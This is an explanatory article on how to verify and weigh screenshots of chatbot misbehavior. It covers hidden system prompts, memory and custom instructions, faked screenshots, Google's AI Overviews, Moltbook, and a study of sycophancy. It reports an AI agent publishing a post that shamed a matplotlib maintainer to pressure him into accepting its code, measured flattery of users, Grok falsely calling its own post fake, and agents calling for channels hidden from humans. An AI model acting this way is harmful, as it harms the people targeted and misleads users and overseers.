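# Verifying and weighing user-shared screenshots of chatbot misbehavior

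## What a chatbot screenshot shows and what it leaves out

A chatbot screenshot is a picture of part of a conversation between a person and an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People often post these screenshots online because the chatbot's answer is funny, useful, wrong, rude or frightening. Much of the public evidence that chatbots misbehave comes in this form. *troubling AI*, a 2024 call for screenshots by Gray and three other researchers, describes the screenshot as a prominent way to document the troubles of AI and gives customers capturing swearing chatbots as one example.

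People have shared screenshots of chatbot misbehavior for about as long as chatbots have existed. When Microsoft and Google first added AI assistants to their search engines, MakeUseOf found online communities "jam-packed" with images of Bing's assistant giving outlandish answers. It warned readers not to believe all of them, since anyone with basic Photoshop skills can change a screenshot's text in five minutes.

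Companies still have good reason to look at these images, because outsiders are often the first to notice a fault in public. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, were repeating jokes from Reddit and ideas from the satirical paper *The Onion*, and people shared the worst examples. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on these systems, reported hearing that AI companies internally use the term "screenshot attacks" for bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot (*Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, 2024). The remark is hearsay, and he named no company.

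Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, described a popular screenshot attack in which someone forces a chatbot to answer a controversial question with a bare yes or no, then posts the answer. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had just added a line to Claude's standing instructions that lets it decline the one-word format and explain why. A year earlier, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison had suggested that such instructions often list things the model used to do before its makers told it not to.

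### What goes into one answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's context is everything it received before it produced an output, whether or not a viewer can see it. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* includes system instructions, tools, external data and the message history in the context. The chatbot's software assembles these for each answer, and the person's question may be a small fraction of the total.

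The system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before a conversation to steer the model, and the user usually doesn't see it. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page, reproduces one such prompt in English. The prompt covers products, refusals, tone and much else in thousands of words, and it includes an instruction never to curse unless the person asks for it or curses a lot. A screenshot of Claude swearing at a polite user is therefore some reason to suspect that the chat has an unseen part, though not a strong one, because models don't follow every instruction. A viewer also can't be sure which prompt was in force. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Other chats use versions it doesn't publish.

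Other companies also build products on these models and write their own system prompts. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 account of how its models should behave, gives the example of a developer who casts the model as a math tutor for a 9th grader. If the developer's instructions conflict with the user's, the developer's take precedence. OpenAI writes the system prompts for ChatGPT itself. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it commits never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity, but someone looking at a screenshot can't check whether it has kept that commitment.

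A screenshot may also leave out the user's own settings. Custom instructions are text that a user writes in the account settings and that applies to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters for free accounts and 5,000 for Plus and several other plans, which is more than enough to tell the chatbot to be cruel to the user. ChatGPT also has ready-made personalities that apply across all chats. OpenAI describes the "Cynical" personality as sarcastic and dry, with a habit of teasing.

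Memory is information the chatbot keeps from earlier chats and uses in later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources that can shape a reply, depending on plan and region, including past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may show some of these sources under an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not include every factor. So even an honest user checking their own account may be unable to reconstruct what led to an answer.

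A screenshot can also leave out material that enters during the chat, including uploaded files, web pages, and the descriptions and results of tools (functions the model can call, such as a search). When Willison asked Claude to list its tools in April 2026, it named 23, including one for searching past conversations. Anthropic's published prompts omit those tool descriptions.

The context also includes the earlier turns of the conversation. A person may have spent an hour on a role-play before the two messages that fit on a phone screen. The company may also add text in long chats. For example, Anthropic appends a reminder to the person's message to help Claude follow its instructions. A screenshot is most likely to show the last part of the context, the message that the answer responds to.

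Even the complete context doesn't fully determine a model's answer. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, and adds it to the text. Because of this random sampling, the same input can produce different answers, and one unusual draw early on can change everything after it.

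*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, shows how hard it is to eliminate variation in a model's answers. The company turned off the random draw, so that the software always took the most probable token, and sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A screenshot of any of these answers would look equally normal. The answers varied because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This creates tiny rounding differences, which can tip a close choice between two tokens. With the random draw on, as in ordinary chat, answers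 can differ far more.

| What shapes the answer | Where it comes from | Does an ordinary screenshot show it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer or operator | No |
| Custom instructions, personality setting | User's account settings | No |
| Memory | Earlier chats, files, connected apps | No, unless the answer mentions it |
| Uploaded files, web pages, tools | User, developer or the chatbot's software | Perhaps a file name or a link, rarely the contents |
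| Earlier turns | The same conversation | Only those inside the frame |
| Latest message | User | Usually |
| Random sampling | The chatbot's software | No: one answer appears, without the others that were possible |

### One image, six histories

In an invented example, a post shows a phone screen on which a student has typed "Solve 3x + 7 = 22, it's for homework". The answer below gives x = 5 and adds, "A ten-year-old could do this. Stop wasting my time, idiot." The caption names a popular chatbot and says the insult came out of nowhere. That image could have come about in at least six ways.

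- It did come out of nowhere. The student had default settings and an empty memory, typed the question once and got the insult.
- The student asked for another answer to the same message again and again, which is called regeneration, until a rude one turned up. The chatbot normally hides the earlier answers.
- The custom instructions read "Insult me whenever I ask for help with homework."
- Nobody planned anything, but the student had spent months asking the chatbot for mock abuse, and memory carried the joke into a new chat.
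- Just above the top edge of the picture, the student asked the chatbot to play the meanest teacher in the world.
- The chatbot gave a polite answer, and someone changed the words before taking or posting the picture.

In the last case the screenshot is fabricated, because the model never produced the text. In the other five the text is authentic, meaning that the named model produced it, whatever the cause. Authentic text can still mislead. An output is staged if someone steered the model to produce it and hid the steering, as the student would have done by writing the custom instruction to get the picture and then not mentioning it. The student with the long-running joke staged nothing and may be honestly surprised by the insult, but a reader of the post would be just as wrong about why it appeared.

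Some of these histories fit the screenshot better than others. OpenAI describes its Cynical personality as irreverent but "not hostile", so that setting alone would more easily explain a tease about simple algebra than the word "idiot". But this reasoning can only make some histories more likely than others, because they could all produce the same image.

### Three questions that a viral post runs together

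Even when a screenshot or clip is not fabricated, the text may have come from a different model than the one named. In September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a clip in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. Earlier in the clip, the chatbot had said its underlying model was GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could hand questions to stronger models but hadn't done so in this clip. Anyone who believed the chatbot's statement about its model and took the clip as proof that GPT-6 can't count letters was therefore blaming the wrong model, even though the clip was not faked.

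With Claude, too, the model a user selected is not always the one that answered. Under safeguards that Anthropic described in July 2026, Opus 5 answered some questions sent to Fable 5, in under 5% of sessions on average. Users can also switch models partway through a chat.

A screenshot of a chatbot's reply usually leaves out what led to it. In the autumn of 2026, people on TikTok began telling ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then posting screenshots of its farewell. One repost drew more than 14 million views, according to The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026). In a widely shared version, the chatbot looked back over a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep logs and abandoned recipes, and closed with "Love you, friend." The outlet remarked that nobody had prompted that line. No one appears to have dictated the words, but the user had announced a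 departure as part of a game, and the model had access to months of personal chats through memory. One commenter thought the chatbot talked exactly like the woman it was addressing. A stranger who typed the same message from a new account would probably get a much cooler reply.

A single screenshot shows almost nothing about how typical the output is. Gray and the other organizers say that screenshots highlight the situational and temporary side of an exchange more than patterns of behavior. People also choose what to post, and they have little reason to screenshot a routine answer such as a polite solution to 3x + 7 = 22.

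### Three claims that a post may be used for

The weakest claim a screenshot can support is that a behavior has happened at least once in ordinary use. One authentic screenshot is enough to show this, provided that nobody staged the output. For some behaviors, a single case is already important. If a chatbot has given a child instructions for self-harm even once, the company has something to fix and doesn't need to know how often it happens before acting.

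A second kind of claim is that the behavior happens under certain conditions, for example when memory is on and the user announces that they are leaving. To support this claim, a post has to state those conditions. Steering the model doesn't weaken the claim if the user discloses it. "With this custom instruction, the chatbot insults students" is a valid finding that other people can test. Captions tend to leave out the instruction, perhaps because "the chatbot insults students" is more interesting.

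Readers most often take away a claim about how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions. Supporting that claim requires counting both the bad answers and all the answers from which they came. Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, described many AI-written emails begging his small news outlet for technical help. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026) put the number at dozens over several months and added that the newsroom's staff had reviewed a few conversations in which ChatGPT suggested the outlet. This is very strong evidence that the behavior occurs, stronger than a lone screenshot could be, because the people writing in wanted help with their gadgets and had no obvious reason to invent the referral. But 404 Media didn't estimate how often ChatGPT makes such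 referrals, and dozens of emails could come from a fault that affects one support question in a hundred or one in a million.

The homework insult is weaker evidence on every count. If the first history is true, the screenshot shows that the chatbot has insulted a student without provocation. If the student wrote the custom instruction, it shows only that the model will be rude on request, which few people would find alarming. A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot wants to know how many of 100,000 homework questions asked on default settings would get an insult. The post can't be used to estimate that rate, because it provides at most one such insult and no count of the questions asked.

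## Fabricated screenshots and staged incidents

Faking the homework insult would take a minute or two and almost no skill. The forger asks the chatbot the same question, gets a polite answer, replaces it with the insult using the browser's developer tools, and takes a screenshot. Every major desktop browser has these tools, which let people change the text of a page on their own screen. The company's servers never receive the change, and it disappears when the page reloads. But the browser displays the new words in the site's own font, with the usual spacing and buttons, so the screenshot looks the same as if the chatbot had written them.

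Other forgers change the picture after taking it. MakeUseOf warned about this kind of Photoshop editing, which can leave traces, such as letters that don't quite match their neighbors. An image generator can also draw a whole conversation from a description, without any real chat. In TechRadar's *I spent an afternoon trying to make ChatGPT lie for me*, a reporter who tried to create fake evidence with ChatGPT came away "more worried than I expected".

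Some false examples involve no doctored image. On a site where AI programs have their own accounts, a person can write a post and publish it through one of those accounts. A screenshot of that post is real, but the text is fabricated. A person can also tell the AI what to post and not disclose the instruction. That post is staged rather than fabricated, because a model did produce the words.

People fake chatbot misbehavior for different reasons. In May 2024, social media users were competing to post the most outlandish answers from Google, and some doctored theirs, according to The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024). Most of them were probably joking, but strangers who repost a joke can easily leave out that it was one. Marketers may want a scare that makes their product look necessary, and people who earn money from views gain from anything alarming.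 A rival company could also gain by embarrassing a competitor, though none of the cases below was traced to one. The company whose product appears in the screenshot has the opposite incentive, because it gains if people believe a real failure was faked.

### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

The two most famous bad answers from Google's AI Overviews were real. One was to mix nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off, and the other was to eat at least one rock a day for vitamins and minerals. The New York Times linked the glue to an 11-year-old joke on Reddit and the rocks to *The Onion*. Google acknowledged both answers in a blog post and explained the one about rocks. Practically nobody had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and there was little serious writing on the question. A maker of geological software had republished the satirical article on its website,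 so the overview relied on one of the few pages on the subject.

Google also wrote that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some were obvious and silly. Others seemed to show dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but Google said those overviews never appeared.

The New York Times initially reported one of these fakes as a real result. The screenshot seemed to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression, with a Reddit user as the source. It was convincing because it copied the pattern of the real glue answer. The newspaper published a correction on May 24, based on a Google spokeswoman's statement that the result was fake. Quartz later still listed the bridge answer as something AI Overviews had suggested, just above its account of Google's May 30 blog post denying the depression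 results.

Google, unlike outsiders, could presumably check its own records, but it also had an interest in the worst examples being fake. Its admission that the glue and rocks answers were real makes its denials somewhat more believable, though by then it probably couldn't have denied those anyway. The spokeswoman, Lara Levin, had told the Times that some examples "were doctored or that we couldn't reproduce". Answers vary, so a result that Google couldn't reproduce may still be real, unlike a doctored one.

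Google encouraged anyone who came across these screenshots to check them by running the search themselves. This was a poor test, because Google was changing the feature at the same time. Google said it had removed some responses and restricted when overviews appear, with extra limits for health searches. *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (The New York Times, 2024) reported that, within weeks of the launch, only one of the six sample queries Google had offered the public still produced an overview. Someone who searched for advice on smoking while pregnant and got no overview couldn't tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had switched overviews off for that search.

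Reporters who got false answers themselves provide better evidence that Google's AI Overviews were really making mistakes. GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up* describes its writer's own search, which returned an overview stating that dogs have played in the National Football League. Later, people found that AI Overviews would explain sayings that don't exist. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes its reporters' search for the meaning of "milk the thunder", which returned an overview citing a page that didn't contain the phrase. When they repeated the search, Google highlighted entirely different sources.

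Cropping can also make a screenshot misleading. After the Guardian reported that health experts had found misleading medical advice in AI Overviews, Google replied that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. One 2024 overview recommended, in bold type, cleaning a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which can produce chlorine gas when mixed. The instructions in smaller type were to use one and then the other. A screenshot cropped to the bold type would make a bad answer look even worse.

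### Moltbook, early 2026

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 as a social network for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take some actions on their own. It works much like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, while people watch.

Within days, screenshots from the site were frightening people elsewhere. Brown (2026) describes several in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*. One post proposed a language that only agents could understand, another asked why agents communicate in English, and a third seemed to call for private spaces away from human eyes. The New York Post announced in a headline that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall".

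Harlan Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. Stewart, quoted in 9to5Mac's *'Reddit for bots' Moltbook (probably) isn't being used to plot an AI uprising*, said the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Stewart handles communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A real AI plot would have supported the institute's case, so Stewart had no obvious motive to debunk the screenshots.

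The missing post is good evidence of fabrication, though someone could also have deleted a real one, and Brown writes only that it "may have never existed". The marketing links are harder to interpret. The writer Scott Alexander noticed that an agent called Eudaemon_0, which was campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents, preferred an app built by its own human user. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, he interprets this as excessive loyalty on the agent's part, "maybe with a side of direct human puppeteering". An agent that helps its owner build a messaging app has probably seen a lot about that app in its context, and it might promote the app without being told to. The post would then be authentic. A commercial link therefore makes human involvement more likely but doesn't prove that a person wrote the post.

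People could post as agents on Moltbook. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 humans controlled the site's 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent "was actually AI or just a human with a script" (Fortune, 2026). A Wired reporter easily posed as a bot with ChatGPT's help, according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*. For a time, the site also left every agent's API key (a password that a program uses) in a public database, so anyone who found it could post as any agent.

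Several people did intervene. Daily Dot reported that one X user posted screenshots of the instructions that had made their bot announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". Another person created a Moltbook account in the name of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and got Grok's real X account to verify it. Alexander guesses that this may have taken no more than asking Grok to say it verified the account. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review's summary that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments and that the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy".

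The best-known screenshot, which shows an exchange about private, encrypted channels, may be one of these impostures. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the exchange the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. Santiago Cortes writes in ArtReview that the screenshot was "a complete fabrication", while Business Today (2026) reports MIT Technology Review's conclusion that a human "pretending to be a bot" wrote the post. No model produced the text in either account, but if the second is right, a reader who looked for the post on Moltbook would have found it.

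A genuine screenshot of an authentic post can also describe something that never happened. One owner complained that their agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place, and guessed that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook weren't real.

Even a post that an agent wrote without prompting from its owner may not reveal a plan. Kahn (2026) points out in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that language models learn from a great deal of science fiction and Reddit. Bots on a Reddit-like site are therefore likely to write about wanting a private channel. Once one bot posts about robot consciousness, the post enters the context of every bot that reads it, and more such posts follow.

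Kahn compares the scare to one in 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained bots to bargain over books, hats and balls. The bots had no incentive to stick to English and drifted into a repetitive shorthand. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, but newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down out of fear.

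The viral screenshots also gave a misleading idea of what was on the site. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched 137,485 Moltbook posts for keywords and found anti-human content in 646 (0.47%) and pro-human content in 13,644 (9.92%). Yet the highest-scoring post was called "NUCLEAR WAR" and had 730,718 upvotes, although the researchers counted only 27,269 agents. Votes on that scale can't measure what the agents liked. One post included working code for casting many votes at once.

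Zhang and colleagues also found that activity rose and fell with business hours in North America and Europe. Agents don't sleep, so the researchers took this as indirect evidence that people were running most of them interactively. Other researchers assumed the opposite. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users "in the interaction loop".

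### Using posting times to look for people

Ning Li tried to measure human involvement across all of Moltbook. Complex reported Li's conclusion that people had driven many of the viral stories. The latest version of the study covers 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. It relies on the way OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, wakes each agent at set intervals to check the site. Moltbook's instructions set the minimum interval at four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post regularly, while a person would prompt an agent at irregular times.

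For each account with at least five posts, Li calculated how much the gaps between posts varied:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours also average four hours, but their standard deviation is six hours, so the coefficient is 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

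Li then used an outage to test the method. On January 31, a security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and the site reset every agent's login. If people were actively running the accounts with irregular timing, they should have reconnected their agents first. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

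This confirmation may be weaker than it looks, because the shutdown itself makes an account's timing irregular. Suppose nine of the ten gaps between an agent's posts are four hours long and the tenth is the 44-hour shutdown. The average gap is eight hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the agent's coefficient is 1.5 and the method classes it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than one second, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. If it stayed in, many accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown would look human-influenced no matter who ran them.

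Li's account of the restart is also inconsistent. Li writes that the autonomous share was as high as 47.9% in the days after the restart because agents on automatic timers needed no manual reconfiguration and came back before their human operators did, but the test is supposed to show the reverse.

Even without the shutdown, irregular timing would be only a rough proxy for human prompting. An OpenClaw agent can decide at each check whether to post, and one that posted at a random half of its checks would have a coefficient of about 0.7, too high for the autonomous class, with no person involved. An account could also look autonomous when a person was behind its posts, because someone could give an agent a hostile personality and leave it running, or post prepared text from a script on a timer. The accounts in Li's autonomous class posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two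 hours. That rate is hard to reconcile with regular posting on a minimum four-hour cycle, so at least some of the accounts were probably running on a different timer.

Li also checked whether the posts' content agreed with their timing, using markers such as promotional language and a forced emphasis on being an AI. There was no significant association (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li had no set of posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, so we don't know how often the method misclassifies accounts.

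The study's most quoted finding concerns six subjects that went viral: consciousness, a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages, and agents' habit of writing about "my human". Li looked for the earliest post on each and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. An earlier version of the paper, which Complex quotes, traced three of the six to accounts with irregular timing. The latest version attributes four to people, adding hostility to humans. The first author on that subject had a coefficient of 0.88, in the middle class, but Li counted the subject as human-driven because such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. A fading fad could produce the same drop.

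The phrase "my human" has a more mundane origin in Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. Li left open the question of secret languages, the subject closest to Stewart's three screenshots.

Zero out of six is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of the first authors had a usable timing record. Since 15.3% of the classified accounts were autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). Li also looked for the first post containing keywords such as "existence", which may not be the post that people later shared. So Li's data don't support the claim that these subjects arose without people, but they don't show that people wrote the posts either.

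The evidence of manipulation is stronger for four accounts that posted 32.4% of the comments in the first part of Li's study. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Three of these accounts, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data, with titles about awakening and autonomy. Those posts were probably part of a person's campaign rather than a sign of AI agents' goals.

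### How many viral examples are fake

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many shared screenshots are fake. Google was in the best position to count the fakes of May 2024, but it never gave a number. People can exaggerate debunkings when they repeat them, just as they do scares. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* said Google had claimed that most of the shared screenshots were fake, when Google had said only that a "very large number" were. 9to5Mac summarized Stewart's result as a finding that the widely cited posts "were fake", although Stewart had found only one that didn't exist.

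Stewart's one-in-three figure also can't serve as an estimate for chatbot screenshots in general, because it comes from the most viral posts about one frightening subject on one unusual website.

The share of fakes probably depends on what the screenshot shows. The Miami Herald reported that the AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times on SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 90%. If everyday questions are roughly as hard, someone who wants a screenshot of a factual error needs perhaps ten tries to get a real one, so they have little reason to forge it. But they might never get a real overview telling a depressed person to jump off a bridge, and they could forge one in a minute. Fakes should therefore be more common among the most shocking examples, which are also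 the ones people most want to share. This argument rests only on incentives, but the dangerous health answers that Google disowned are consistent with it.

### What the picture itself can still give away

Mismatched fonts and smudged letters still expose careless forgeries, but editing the text in a browser leaves no such signs, and image generators are now good enough at lettering and layout that a fully generated picture may have no obvious flaws either. A clean-looking screenshot is therefore almost no evidence that the chatbot wrote the words.

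A single detail that couldn't have been on the screen can be enough to expose a fake. The screenshot may name a model that the company hadn't released on the date shown, or include a button that the product has never had. But companies often change their designs and test different versions on different users, so a layout that merely looks unfamiliar may be genuine.

The most useful details in a screenshot are often those a reader can check elsewhere. Stewart found the missing Moltbook post by looking for it on the site. Readers could have tried the same with the Golden Gate Bridge answer, which cited a Reddit user. The glue answer was based on a real Reddit joke, so failing to find one about the bridge would have been a reason for suspicion. Finding one wouldn't have proved the screenshot real, because a forger could have found the joke and cited it. When a post includes a shared link to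 the conversation, a reader can check the text on the company's own site, though the conversation may still be staged.

A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, may turn up an uncropped version or an earlier post that presents it as a joke. It's better to open those pages than to trust an AI summary of them. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes how an overview can draw on social media posts in the search results that attach a false claim to the picture.

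Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. In June 2025, X users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Chatbots are unreliable for this. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, and the models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had published articles on the same material.

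Grok has misjudged both fake and authentic images of posts. Mediaite's *'FFS!' Musk Forced to Shut Down Wild Claim From His Own AI Bot* reports that when X users asked about a picture of a supposed post by Musk, Grok replied that the post "likely existed and was deleted". Musk answered that it was fake. In July 2025, Grok posted about Musk's interactions with Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* recounts that the post disappeared almost a day later and that Grok then began telling people, "The screenshot is fake", although the screenshot was authentic.

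## Hidden instructions, memory and repeated tries behind real outputs

Even when a chatbot really produced the text in a screenshot, the picture doesn't show why. Suppose the student in the homework example had filmed the phone while typing the question, and the video showed the insult. That would rule out edited text, but not a custom instruction, a running joke in memory, or forty polite answers that the student had already discarded. The chatbot's defenders tend to blame every bad output on something like this, while its critics tend to assume there was no such cause.

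### How much memory changes an answer

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's history changes a model's sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their usual requests. Each student had a single continuous conversation, averaging 90 messages and about 34,000 tokens.

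The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who was at fault in a quarrel. They used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question such as "Was I wrong for not reacting more enthusiastically?" An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

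Each model answered first with no context and then with context from a particular student. In one version, the context was the student's whole conversation. In another, it was a memory profile that summarized what the conversation had revealed about the student, and an instruction to personalize the answer.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversation | Change with the memory profile |
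|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. Someone whose chatbot has a memory profile of them could post a screenshot of it taking their side in a quarrel, while a stranger who typed the same question into a new account could get a reprimand, and both would be reporting honestly.

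The profile only summarized the conversation, yet for three of the models it had a much larger effect than the conversation itself. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, had more effect than the facts about the student. Their design can't confirm this, because the profile differed from the conversation both in being a summary and in including the instruction. If they are right, a sentence that the company adds without showing the user may affect the output more than anything the user has told the chatbot.

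Context that has nothing to do with the user can also increase sycophancy. When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, mostly about factual questions and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Llama figure is less reliable because the model produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated conversations, which the researchers had to exclude.

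In a second experiment, two of the models explained policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Having the conversation as context made no significant difference on average, but the rating rose by about a quarter to half a point when the model could accurately infer the student's politics from it. So a chatbot that remembers many conversations with someone about recipes won't necessarily slant its political answers toward that person's views.

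These numbers don't carry over directly to a screenshot from late 2026. The researchers made their own memory profiles instead of using a commercial chatbot's memory feature, and companies have since released newer models than the five tested. GPT 5.1, the newest of those five, showed no significant change. The experiment also tested fairly gentle context, since nobody told the models to flatter the students. A direct custom instruction such as "Insult me whenever I ask for help with homework" would probably have a larger effect, because companies train their models to follow instructions.

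### The agent that attacked a programmer

In February 2026, a dispute over one AI agent showed how hard it can be to find the cause of an output even when the whole text is public. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change that might make matplotlib slightly faster. The project had labeled the task a "Good first issue". The submission was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it.

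The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. 404 Media quotes the post's accusation of gatekeeping and its claim that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". In a later post, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Shambaugh described the attack as an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code and called it a "first-of-its-kind case study of misaligned AI behavior in the wild".

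That description holds only if the agent acted on its own. As with the viral posts on Moltbook, readers couldn't tell whether a person had written the text or told the agent what to write.

Attention soon turned to the agent's personality file, a text file that describes its character and forms part of its context. OpenClaw gives one to each agent. According to The Decoder, the standard version includes the line "You are not a chatbot. You are becoming someone" and an invitation to update the file as the agent learns who it is. So even a hostile personality file wouldn't have proved that a person wanted the agent to be hostile, because the agent might have written the hostile lines itself.

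Shambaugh thought it entirely possible that nobody had ordered the attack. In this scenario, the agent starts out as a specialist in scientific programming, treats the rejection as an attack on its identity, and writes a vengeful post because it is following instructions in its file to be resourceful and opinionated. About a quarter of commenters believed the agent's version of the dispute. Ars Technica pulled an article about the incident because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

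The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that they called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator had switched it between several AI models. The operator claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before publication, and apologized to Shambaugh.

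The operator also released the agent's personality file. It contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down or be intimidated, but no instruction to attack anyone. This makes Shambaugh's scenario more believable, because a model with those lines in its context could plausibly respond to a rejection with a public complaint even if no one had suggested Shambaugh as a target.

But a personality file is only part of an agent's context. It doesn't show what the operator typed to the agent on the day of the rejection, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to deny it. The operator could also have edited the file before releasing it. Even if the released text is accurate, it doesn't show who wrote each line. With a complete log of the agent's inputs, readers could have answered most of these questions.

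The disclosure also left it unclear which company's model wrote the post, since the operator had used several. This matters to anyone who cites the incident as evidence about a particular model. Even if the operator's account is entirely true, the incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) includes the word "allegedly" in its title for the incident, which seems right.

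If the operator was telling the truth, the hidden instructions would explain the attack, but the case would still be worrying. A few lines encouraging an agent to be stubborn are much milder than an order to attack someone, and many people who set up agents might write something similar without expecting harm.

### When the developer wrote the hidden instructions

The hidden instructions behind an offensive answer can come from the chatbot's developer, although people often point to hidden context to defend a chatbot, for example by guessing that a user must have asked for the answer. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments on X and praised Hitler, partly because of hidden instructions from xAI.

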